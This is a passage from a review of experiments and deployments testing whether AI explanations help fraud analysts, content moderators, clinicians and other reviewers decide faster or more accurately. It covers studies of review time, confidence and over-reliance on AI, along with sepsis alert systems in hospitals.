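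The researchers report that only three analysts were available, so they randomly assigned payments, rather than analysts, to conditions. To check whether one unusual analyst had caused the results, they fitted a model that accounted for differences between analysts and in order value. The effects on reported times were nearly the same. Showing the score cut the time by 28 seconds, and adding an explanation raised it again by 16 seconds with TreeSHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter. The slowdown was therefore not due to one analyst, but three people are too few to tell how analysts elsewhere would react.

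### Confidence without better decisions

After each case, the analysts rated their confidence and said whether they had enough information. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only and 24% with the score, and the real explanations added more than 10 points. They rated the information 4 or 5 out of 5 in 43% of cases with data only and 54% with the score, and explanations added about 10 points here too. The extra confidence from explanations did not lead to measurably better decisions or fewer escalations.

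Analysts were no more confident with the fake explanations than with the score alone, and they rated the information much worse than when they had no explanation, although the screen showed the same data and score. Yet they escalated less often than in any other condition. A bank that judged explanations by asking its analysts would have correctly identified the fakes, but it would also have concluded that the real methods worked.

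The fixed order of the conditions is less of a problem for the confidence results than for the review times. If only practice had raised confidence, it should have been highest in the last conditions, but it fell when the fake explanations appeared. The content of the real explanations must therefore have contributed something to the analysts' confidence.

### Eight kinds of Shapley value

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues avoided the fixed order by showing explanations at random. Their 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases about card fraud, credit, incomes and maternal health. Some cases had no explanation, and the rest had one of eight variants of Shapley value, which differ in what replaces an absent input. Participants decided whether a case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The researchers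 then estimated the effect of each variant, allowing for the difficulty of the case and the experience of the participant:

| Variant | Typical review time | Odds of a correct decision | Odds of higher confidence | Odds of rating it clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | +16% | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Baseline of averages | +3% | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | +11% | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
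| Marginal | +1% | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | +6% | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | +5% | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 0% | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | +4% | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

The first three columns of figures compare each variant with no explanation, and the last compares each with the average variant. An odds ratio of 1.00 means no change. An odds ratio of 1.58 would turn an even chance of a higher confidence rating into a 61% chance.

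None of the effects on accuracy was distinguishable from chance. The study rules out a dramatic improvement, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful one. For example, if participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the true figure with the joint-marginal variant could be anywhere from about 77% to 87%.

No variant shortened the typical review. The baseline of zeros clearly lengthened it, and the uniform variant, which fills gaps with random values from the whole possible range, probably did too. If explanations save effort on hard cases, they should help most in the slowest reviews. In those, the baseline of averages cut the time by 12%, but this was within the margin of error, and the counterfactual variant added 15%. Practice had a much clearer effect, with participants getting faster as they reviewed more cases. This supports the suspicion that practice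 also affected the earlier experiments.

According to the paper's abstract, explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", but the results are more mixed. All eight figures are above 1.00, but the increase is clear only for the conditional and counterfactual variants and the baseline of averages. It is borderline for the filtered conditional variant. The other four, including the marginal variant, could have had no effect, so a bank could choose a variant that showed no clear effect on confidence.

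The abstract also mentions professional analysts, but only 5 of the 37 participants were fraud professionals. They typically took 12% less time than the others and were no more accurate. About half of the participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as high, so the results mainly describe people who understand it.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, because participants grew more confident but not more accurate. The worry is reasonable, but higher confidence alone doesn't show that participants over-relied on the scores. That would require evidence that they accepted wrong scores more often with an explanation than without one. If they had accepted many more wrong scores, accuracy should have fallen, and it didn't clearly fall for any variant.

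The standard computer tests of explanations did not predict these reactions. The baseline of zeros did best on the deletion test, but participants found it the most confusing. The filtered conditional variant, which compares a case only with past cases that scored in a chosen range, did best on the insertion test and concentrated the score on the fewest inputs, but participants also found it confusing. They found the joint-marginal variant, which fills each gap independently of the others, the clearest, although it did not come first on any of the tests of explanation quality. Explanations with fewer important inputs were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the usual assumption that short explanations are easier to use.

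### Why the studies seem to disagree

Neither experiment established that explanations improve decisions. Jesus and colleagues found that explanations helped analysts recover from the harm done by the score, while Amarasinghe and colleagues found that explanations brought no benefit and slowed analysts down. This contradiction comes partly from how the papers describe the earlier result. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier paper attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

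The findings on the effect of the score are harder to reconcile. In the earlier experiment, analysts with the score caught fewer frauds and also refused more honest customers, so the artificial fraud rate can't fully explain this result. The sample was small, and the score's apparent harm may have been due to chance. The later experiment used a realistic fraud rate and two and a half times as many payments for this comparison, so its more favourable result is the better guide.

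On review time, the two experiments are closer than the published averages suggest. Jesus and colleagues' analysts couldn't escalate, so their times should be compared with the later times after removing the penalty:

| Shown to the analysts | Jesus and colleagues, seconds | Amarasinghe and colleagues, without penalty, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 59.5 | 43.8 |
| Score | 44.6 | 38.1 |
| Score and LIME | 50.3 | 42.1 |
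| Score and TreeSHAP | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 43.0 | 48.8 |

Review time averaged 46.3 seconds across the three explanation methods in both experiments. The analysts were faster with the score alone in the second experiment, so explanations appear to add 8 seconds there, compared with 2 in the first. On the queue of 10,890 flags, these differences would add between 5 and 25 hours of work.

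The order of the three methods by speed reversed between the two experiments, even though the analysts and the retailer were the same. TreeInterpreter was the fastest in the earlier experiment and the slowest in the later one, while LIME went from slowest to fastest. Jesus and colleagues reported that analysts were significantly faster with TreeInterpreter than with the other two methods, but a bank would be unwise to choose a method on that basis.

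### What the analysts asked for

In interviews after the later experiment, the analysts suggested using the explanation to rearrange the screen so that the relevant data came first, which would reduce their reading instead of adding to it. They also suggested the comparison with past decisions mentioned earlier, which would help them learn when to trust an explanation. They did not ask for more accurate attributions.

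The analysts also mentioned feedback. At work they find out over time which of their decisions were wrong, but the experiment was too short for that. An analyst who learns that payments with a certain explanation usually turn out to be legitimate could use that knowledge to close similar cases quickly. Amarasinghe and colleagues propose testing this by letting analysts practise with each kind of explanation and reviewing their performance before starting the measurements.

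Designers have built screens that partly meet these wishes. *Demonstration of a Prototype for Credit Card Fraud Management* (2017) presents two dashboards that combine the reasons for a flag with its context and links to other transactions. *DigitalTraces*, a tool from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, stacks timelines of a customer's banking sessions, devices and payments. Two fraud analysts tried it while thinking aloud and said it gave them intuitive insights. Think-aloud tests like this can reveal what is confusing about a screen, but they can't establish whether analysts decide faster or better.

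### Tree models and one research group

Feedzai staff co-wrote all three papers that involved professional analysts, and two of them used the same three analysts. Feedzai sells fraud-detection software and had little to gain from finding that explanations don't help, which makes the results more believable. But the screens, the customers and the analysts' training may be unusual in ways that outsiders can't check. Other researchers have trouble getting access. *The design of user interfaces for the SPEEDD prototype*, a report from the European project behind the Birmingham dashboards, had to rely on informal talks with bank staff and on published work, because banks are unwilling to share information about how they prevent fraud.

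The four studies used random forests, gradient-boosted trees and logistic regression, not deep networks, and each case was a single row of data. These conditions favour feature attributions, because software can calculate Shapley values exactly for trees, while the fast methods for networks only approximate them. The same bar chart is therefore unlikely to help analysts more when a network has scored the same kind of payment.

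Explanations could save more time when a network scores a long history. The retailer's analysts could look through the facts about one payment in under a minute, so an explanation had little searching to save them. If a flag depends on one change of settings among hundreds of account events, pointing to that event could save a reviewer several minutes, but none of these studies tested this. They also left out money-laundering investigations, which can take hours, and explanations in the form of counterfactuals, similar past cases or prose from a language model. The only written reasons were the short reason codes that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed next to their bar charts.

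## Experiments with moderators, clinicians and the general public

The fraud trials involved few professionals and tested only feature attributions. Experiments in other fields have had more participants and tested more kinds of explanation, including marked words, heat maps and written rationales. In one, an explanation did make professional reviewers faster.

### Tagged posts for moderators

Calabrese and colleagues asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to each judge 2,400 posts for hate speech. The moderators saw 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on the words that named the target and the words that made up the abuse. The researchers varied the order of the three settings and rotated the batches of posts among them, so an unusually easy batch could not produce the overall result.

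The moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Tags saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The rule text made no difference. Accuracy didn't clearly change in either setting, even on harmless posts or posts with wrong explanations. At this pace, the queue of 10,890 flags would take about 55 hours, and tags would save four hours.

The average hides large differences between people. The fastest moderator took 6.58 seconds per post without an explanation and the slowest took 45.03. The two kinds of explanation also affected individuals differently:

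| Explanation | Moderators who got faster | No clear change | Moderators who got slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule text | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Tags | 9 | 13 | 3 |

All three moderators who slowed down with tags had seen the tagged posts first. The posts came from a public dataset, and about half the moderators said these posts differed from the ones they usually review, so moderators were probably slower on the first batch while they got used to the material. Tags came first for nine moderators and each of the other settings came first for eight, so any such effect would make tags look slightly worse than they are.

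The moderators' accounts are consistent with the timings. Fifteen said they consistently used the tags, but only two said the same of the rule text. Most looked at the rule only when in doubt, which makes sense for people who already know the policy.

These tags were based on human annotations and were much better than models of the time could produce. The researchers improved them with simple rules, then checked and edited them by hand. They deliberately included some errors, but 80% of the posts had correct explanations. Some moderators still complained about the mistakes. The result shows what good tags can do, and a platform using a weaker model might save less time or none.

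The mix of posts also favoured the tags. Nine in ten posts broke the rules, compared with 8% in the queue of 10,890 flags. A tag that marks the abuse helps a moderator confirm a violation quickly, but it may help less when the moderator has to establish that a post is harmless.

Newer systems can write such explanations automatically. *MoMoE* (2025) presents one for Reddit moderators, in which a language model writes a summary of up to 25 words and lists up to three passages that probably led to the decision. If the system recommends keeping the comment, it lists no passages. The Snapchat timings don't apply to this format, because the listed passages are the language model's guess and aren't labeled with each phrase's role in a rule.

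### Heat maps and written reasons for clinicians

In a clinical experiment, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations slowed decisions. Participants took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds, about 20% longer, with a combined text and visual explanation. They spent no more time on cases with wrong explanations than on cases with correct ones, which suggests that they either missed the errors or didn't stop to investigate them.

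The extra time might be worthwhile if it improved diagnoses. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the field, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The prediction clearly helped, but the heat map's additional 0.8 points, about one more correct reading for every five surgeons, could easily be chance. The surgeons also went through the three conditions in that order, so practice may have contributed to both gains, as in the fraud trials.

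In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants tried to identify genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, first on their own and then again with an AI's help. Correct predictions led many to fix their mistakes, while wrong ones either had no clear effect or led people to abandon a correct answer. The pattern was similar with and without explanations.

Explanations may have helped participants adjust their confidence according to whether the AI was right, but the estimates are too imprecise to rely on. After a wrong prediction, confidence fell by an average of 0.154 points with an explanation and 0.056 without one. After a correct prediction, it rose by 0.409 points with an explanation and 0.296 without one. Such an effect could matter in practice because people who lose confidence when the AI is wrong might ask a colleague for help.

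*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but the researchers included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such cases, anything that persuades clinicians to agree with the AI will raise their accuracy, including an explanation that would mislead them when the AI is wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that clinicians became better at telling good advice from bad.

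Sound evidence is scarce in this field. The review of medical imaging rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In the most rigorous study, according to the review, 118 people compared counterfactual explanations with two kinds of feature attribution. The counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts.

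### How long each format takes

In the dropout experiment described earlier, Spillner and colleagues found that members of the public took about two to four times as long with an explanation as with a bare suggestion, depending on the explanation's format. The baseline in their statistical model was about four seconds. A paragraph of text, the slowest format, would therefore add about 12 seconds per case, or about 36 hours over the queue of 10,890 flags.

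These ratios may partly reflect the study's design, because the researchers tested the bare suggestion and the highlights in a first round with scripted AI answers, and the chart and the paragraph in a second round with a real model. Participants also gained little from the reading. They were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestion, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

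Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, tried to make written reasons readable at a glance. Their 44 participants watched short videos of everyday activities and accepted or dismissed an action that an AI recommended on a simulated smartwatch. Some recommendations came with a short text, and others with four brief items naming the person's goal, activity, location and the object they were using. In a third version, these items appeared automatically only when the AI was unsure; otherwise, participants could press a button to see them.

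Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively. GPT-4 gave an answer and, in some conditions, also wrote its reasons, highlighted parts of the tutor's words, or both. The following table compares the times from this experiment and the earlier ones. Each figure is the change from the same task without an explanation, which for the tutoring and dropout tasks means the AI's answer alone.

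| Experiment | Format | Change in seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Calabrese and colleagues, moderators | Tags | −1.3 |
| Calabrese and colleagues, moderators | Rule text | 0.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, public | Four short items | +1.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, public | Short items, shown automatically if the AI was unsure | +2.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, public | Ordinary text | +4.6 |
| Spillner and colleagues, public | Highlights | about +3.5 |
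| Spillner and colleagues, public | Bar chart | about +9 |
| Spillner and colleagues, public | Paragraph | about +12 |
| Chen and colleagues, tutors | Text | +4.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, tutors | Highlights | +5.2 |
| *Fool Me Once?*, clinical task | Text and visual explanation | +7.1 |

Only the tags saved time. Moderators have to read the post anyway, so tags inside it add little reading, and each tag gives part of the answer the moderator needs. Putting the explanation inside the text isn't enough to save time. GPT-4's highlights also marked the text under review, but tutors took slightly longer with them than with its written reasons. The highlights showed which words GPT-4 had classed as good praise, but not why. The tutors also needed only about six seconds to judge a response without an explanation, so there was little time to save.

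The time spent reading explanations may matter less on longer tasks. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports an average of 3.55 minutes per scenario with explanations and 3.68 without, a difference that could be due to chance. That time included watching a video, assembling an answer and writing a short justification. A money-laundering investigation takes far longer, so ten seconds of reading would hardly affect its length, but the same ten seconds would add substantially to the review of a payment that an analyst decides in under a minute.

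In Wang and colleagues' experiment, shortening an explanation cut the time it added by more than half, but even four short items took longer than none. Hiding the items until participants needed them didn't help, and 30 of the 44 participants complained about the extra effort, such as having to press a button.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Written reasons also make people agree with the AI more often. Marusich and colleagues showed the GPT-4o predictions described earlier to 320 online participants, who made 20 decisions each. Some saw only the prediction, and the others also saw one of the three kinds of rationale, from neutral to extremely persuasive. Participants followed the AI more often with a neutral rationale than with the prediction alone, but none of the rationales clearly changed their accuracy. Much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

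An illustration shows how agreement can rise without affecting accuracy. In a task with two possible answers, let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $r_c$ the share of its correct answers that people follow, and $r_w$ the share of its wrong answers that they follow. Their accuracy is

$$A = a\,r_c + (1-a)(1-r_w)$$

Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow 85% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The people are then right in 71.5% of cases. If a rationale raises those rates to 88% and 67%, people agree with the AI more often, but their accuracy is still 71.5%.

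The same tendency would do more damage in a review queue, because most flags are false. If written reasons persuaded reviewers to uphold 5% more of both the correct and the false flags in the queue of 10,890, the reviewers would catch 45 more harmful events but wrongly act on about 500 more harmless ones.

The timings in this experiment leave out most of the time spent reading the rationale. The rationale appeared word by word, and the timer started only when the text was complete, whereas for a bare prediction it started as soon as the prediction appeared. A quarter of the words came after a 250-millisecond pause and the rest without a pause, so a 100-word rationale would take about six seconds to appear. Even with that time left out, participants took much longer to decide after the extremely persuasive version of the rationale.

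Chen and colleagues' tutoring experiment shows a similar pattern. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80%, so four of the 20 answers in each condition were wrong:

| Shown | Accuracy, tutors | Accuracy, public | Mistakes when the AI was wrong, tutors | Mistakes when the AI was wrong, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI's answer | 70.3% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
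| Answer and text | 72.6% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Answer and highlights | 70.7% | 76.2% | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Answer, text and highlights | 72.9% | 76.8% | 71.8% | 83.9% |

These four cases were hard, since people made many mistakes on them even without the AI, but the AI's wrong answers led to more. Adding text increased over-reliance further but also made people less likely to reject correct advice, so accuracy did not change significantly. Highlights had no clear effect on over-reliance. In every condition, both groups did worse than the AI alone.

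Explanations don't seem to help people avoid being misled by a wrong prediction. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing its explanation. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67% both times. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The sample was small, so the explanations could still have had a modest effect in either direction.

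### Written reasons in a real competition

The people in these experiments had little at stake beyond a small payment. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied a real selection process. In their study, 228 evaluators, including 72 experts, screened 48 entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the entries and rejecting 28. Evaluators worked without AI, with only GPT-4's recommendation, or with its recommendation and written reasons.

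The effect of the reasons depended on the kind of criterion. An objective criterion concerns measurable facts, while a subjective one calls for personal judgement. The table gives the share of entries that evaluators passed, calculated from the researchers' statistical model:

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
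| Reject on objective criteria | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

Written reasons made a clear difference only in the last row. Evaluators working without AI passed about three-quarters of the entries that GPT-4 would have rejected on subjective grounds, but those who saw its reasons passed fewer than half. Experts were as susceptible as non-experts. Deciding whether a joke is demeaning is similarly subjective, so a well-written reason may sway a moderator more easily there than in deciding whether a post contains a particular slur.

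Evaluators' mouse clicks give some idea of how this happened. When GPT-4 gave reasons for rejecting an entry on objective criteria, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. This pattern did not appear when GPT-4 gave reasons for rejecting an entry on subjective criteria. The researchers suggest that the written reasons made evaluators feel less need to investigate for themselves, though clicks are a crude measure of attention.

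The additional agreement didn't produce better selections. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiment, reports that evaluators with either kind of AI help did better than those without it, but adding reasons to the recommendation brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in a still newer version of the paper, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons led evaluators to reject more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance. In flag review, the equivalent mistake is upholding a flag on an honest customer.

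Reviewers are often valuable because they know something the AI doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) argues that an AI's reasoning can displace that knowledge. Participants first assessed candidates on their own, then saw a recommendation with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. Because they had already made their own judgement, the result can't be explained by people using the AI's reasoning to avoid thinking about the case. A fraud analyst who has spoken to a customer could similarly give that conversation too little weight.

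### Explanations that added something new

Some experiments did find that explanations improved decisions. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested explanations of forecasts about business processes. Participants performed better after seeing counterfactual explanations than before, mainly in the group told that the AI was less accurate. That group had also done better than the other participants before seeing any explanation. People who expect errors may examine an explanation more critically, so explanations might help a bank's analysts more if the bank tells them how often the monitor is wrong.

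Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, changed what the explanation contained. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses, then to revise each estimate after seeing an AI's prediction. Two of the six facts about each house were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and shown on a disguised scale, so the AI could use them but people could not.

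The researchers adapted SHAP to highlight the inputs that gave the AI information people tended to miss. They identified these inputs from estimates that other people had made without AI. The prediction alone reduced the average error by 5.96 percentage points, compared with 5.88 when ordinary SHAP values were added and 6.94 when the highlights were added too. With a second AI that didn't use the two disguised facts, the same kind of explanation reduced the error by only 5.31 points. The highlights therefore helped when the AI had information that people lacked, a situation the researchers had deliberately created.

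A bank could try the same approach with its analysts' past decisions, but it would need decisions they made without seeing the score. Most review systems don't produce these, so the bank could collect some by hiding the score on a sample of cases.

The earlier reanalysis by Guo and colleagues supports this account. Explanations helped people detect fake hotel reviews but didn't help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, where the explanations contained little that people hadn't already worked out. The researchers recommend first testing people without explanations to find out what they overlook. A fraud team could study which false flags its analysts uphold, then design the review screen to highlight the facts they missed.

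### Pooled results

Meta-analyses, which combine many experiments statistically, seem to give conflicting results on explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which software updates as new studies appear, finds that people gained more from AI in experiments where the AI's answers came with explanations (p = 0.002). But it measures the gain against people working without AI, so the gain includes the benefit of the AI's answer. It also compares different experiments with each other, and those with explanations may have used better models or more suitable tasks.

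A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, cited by Marusich and colleagues, found that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions beyond the AI's prediction alone. Most of the individual experiments, including those with fraud analysts, had similar results. This comparison is relevant to a bank that already shows analysts a score and is considering adding explanations.

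A person working with AI also often does worse than the better of the two would alone, according to a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues cited in the house-price study. In *AutoAnalysis*, the strongest predictor of whether AI improved people's performance was whether the person or the AI was better at the task. People gained a lot when the AI was better than they were and little when it was worse. Improving the monitor may therefore help reviewers more than explaining it, unless the reviewers already outperform it.

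Few experiments have tested whether people learn to use explanations over time. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found ten studies that told participants how well they were doing, and only four of those included explanations. The retailer's fraud analysts said they needed such feedback to learn when to trust an explanation. But when Marusich and colleagues told participants after each of 20 decisions whether they had been right, the rationales still didn't improve their accuracy. That may have been too little practice, since an analyst makes far more than 20 decisions in a week.

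### What lay participants can show about professionals

Most of these participants were members of the public working online, but some of their behaviour probably resembles that of professionals. In the tutoring experiment, tutors spent about as long on each format as the public did. In the MIT Solve competition, reasons for subjective rejections influenced experts and non-experts to a similar degree. Lay experiments are therefore useful for testing whether a format is slow to read or makes people too compliant, and they cost much less than a trial with fraud analysts.

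Experiments with the general public are a weaker guide to how well professionals use the AI's advice. The tutors rejected more of the AI's correct answers than the public did, and benefited less from its help. They were 17 years younger on average, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. *AutoAnalysis* finds the opposite tendency across many experiments, where online workers gained less from AI than other participants. Neither result applies easily to a fraud team.

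Reviewers' knowledge of AI matters as well as their knowledge of the job, and an explanation format that is safe for one group may be risky for another. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants with AI experience who read text explanations followed the AI in 36.9% of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right, about half the rate of those without such experience. But bar charts misled the experienced group more, in 59.0% of such cases.

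Tasks for lay participants also leave out much of a professional's work. The participants couldn't phone a cardholder or search an account's history, so an explanation couldn't save them those steps. They didn't know the rules by heart either. Calabrese and colleagues expected explanations to have a larger effect on newly trained online workers than on moderators who know the policy. A test on the public might therefore have found that the rule text saved time, even though most of the professionals at Snapchat looked at it only in doubtful cases.

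## Deployed systems, interviews and surveys on trust

Professional reviewers can examine the patient, phone the customer or ask a colleague about a flag, and they see how a monitor behaves over months. Studies of monitors in daily use include these conditions but rarely compare the same monitor with and without an explanation, so they are better evidence of whether reviewers accept a monitor than of why they do.

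People state their trust in interviews and questionnaires and show their reliance in their decisions. Both are warranted only if they match how often the monitor is right. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of explanation designs for security analysts, therefore argues that a good explanation should sometimes make people more sceptical. Reviewers can also have warranted trust in a monitor without believing every flag. In the queue of 10,890 flags, only 8% are correct, so a sensible reviewer expects each flag to be wrong but still thinks it worth checking.

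Reviewers, supervisors, and customers or patients want different things from an explanation (see the section on regulation). Managers must also decide whether to keep the whole system.

### A sepsis alert that gives no reasons

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Since November 2018, Duke University Hospital has used Sepsis Watch, a deep network that recalculates each adult emergency patient's risk of sepsis every hour. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), the project team's account, says the team deliberately had the system give no reasons for its scores. US rules promote the same treatment whatever the cause of the sepsis, so knowing the reason for a score would not change what the staff did next.

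The team focused instead on how staff use the score. A specially trained nurse watches the list of patients, reads the records of those at high risk and phones the emergency physician about each of them, who makes the diagnosis. Patients with a score above 60% appear in red on the list, but only about one in five of them had sepsis. An earlier alert at the hospital had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. With Sepsis Watch, the physician gets calls instead of pop-ups but still has to deal with false alarms. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a later review, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk.

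Clinicians reviewed past cases to help set the threshold, and the system ran silently for three months before launch. The team presented its successes and failures at staff meetings. It also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based on drug labels, which listed the model's accuracy and warned that the model could not explain high scores. Managers got different evidence, including a pre-registered clinical trial and an outside safety board. The clinical team also discussed switching the system off if care did not improve.

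Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. The nurses praised the model's accuracy, but the physicians trusted it less. One physician complained that ordering blood cultures always led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. If so, the network was partly detecting the physician's own suspicion of infection, and the flag added little. A feature attribution would have ranked blood cultures near the top and probably lowered the physician's trust further, with good reason.

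The interviews also suggest that Sepsis Watch did not succeed entirely without explanations. One nurse described opening each call with facts from the patient's record, such as a cough and the tests already ordered, to show that it wasn't a "cold call". The physician therefore heard reasons for concern, though they came from a colleague and were about the patient, not the score. Nurses with little information about a patient often waited for more to appear in the record before they felt confident enough to call. A reason for the score might have shortened that wait, but nobody tested this.

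The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, claims that Duke now completes the required sepsis treatment within three hours twice as often as before. The launch also made nurses responsible for following up on each treatment step, so we can't tell from this before-and-after figure how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the nurses.

### Explanations that clinicians had no time for

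The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), another sepsis monitor, does offer an explanation. Its screen lists the measurements the model used and stars the most important ones. The software chooses these by replacing each value with the population average and checking how much the predicted risk changes. This is quick, but because it changes one value at a time, it can count the joint effect of two measurements twice, once for each, as in the earlier example of the new device and the new address.

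Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed hospital. Several of the researchers had helped develop TREWS. The clinicians had little time to explore features such as the stars. Some wrongly believed that the model only checked whether measurements crossed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert did. The clinicians nevertheless used TREWS, and did not think that understanding its logic for an individual patient would change their decision.

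The clinicians trusted TREWS because they had watched it with many patients, colleagues had recommended it and studies had tested its accuracy. One physician wanted to know whether the patients in those studies resembled the hospital's own. This concerns the whole model, so clinicians can't learn it from a list of starred measurements.

Clinicians may want explanations most before they have used a system. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, staff interviewed before their hospital introduced a sepsis alert wanted to know which factors went into its predictions. Because these were different people at a different hospital, the contrast with TREWS may have other causes.

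At the staff's request, TREWS waited to raise an alert until a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so a doctor could confirm the problem at the bedside. This made alerts easier to check without explaining the model, but it lost some of the early warning that a predictive model is supposed to give.

Across five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in two years. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they judged. Henry and colleagues compare the 89% with response rates of 6% to 45% for most other systems that don't have dedicated staff. Clinicians thus relied heavily on the alerts even though they largely ignored the explanation.

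Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7% lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. The researchers call this an association because slow responses may reflect overwhelmed teams whose patients would have done worse anyway. The comparison also can't show whether the stars helped, because they were on the screen in both groups.

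### A fall in deaths at San Diego

The strongest outcome figures for a deep-learning alert come from COMPOSER, a system that sends nurses sepsis warnings. The University of California San Diego introduced it in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the project, notes that the warning lists the top predictive features next to the score, and calls this an essential step.

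Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. They used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without the alert:

| Outcome | Before | Expected without the alert | Observed with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
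| Received the full set of treatment steps | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

The estimated benefit is 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives, with a range of 0.3 to 3.5 points. More than half of it depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen, since the observed rate fell by only 0.8 points. The fall was clear at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues did not study patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

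Every nurse who received the alert saw the top features, so the study can't show whether a bare score would have worked as well. Nurses may also have accepted COMPOSER for other reasons. It labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction, which the developers say cut false alarms by 75%. Each nurse also received an average of only 1.65 alerts a month, while the retailer's fraud analysts decided about that many cases every two minutes. Nurses closed just 5.9% of the alerts without acknowledging them, but acknowledging an alert didn't mean agreeing with it, since one of the possible responses was "No Infection Suspected".

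Responding to an alert may not change the patient's care either. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of another sepsis warning in which 180 nurses and 107 other clinicians assessed 362 alerts. In that study, 30% of the nurses and 9% of the other clinicians reported that an alert had changed the patient's care.

### Security analysts compare rules with networks

Security operations centres watch an organisation's computers for attacks, and most of their alerts are also false. In the five-month project mentioned earlier, Eriksson and Grov asked ten people from one such centre to compare two kinds of alert for the same sort of attack, a scan for open connections. The first came from a written rule that fires when one address sends more than 50 packets in a second. The second came from a deep network, and the analysts saw it without an explanation, with LIME and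 with SHAP.

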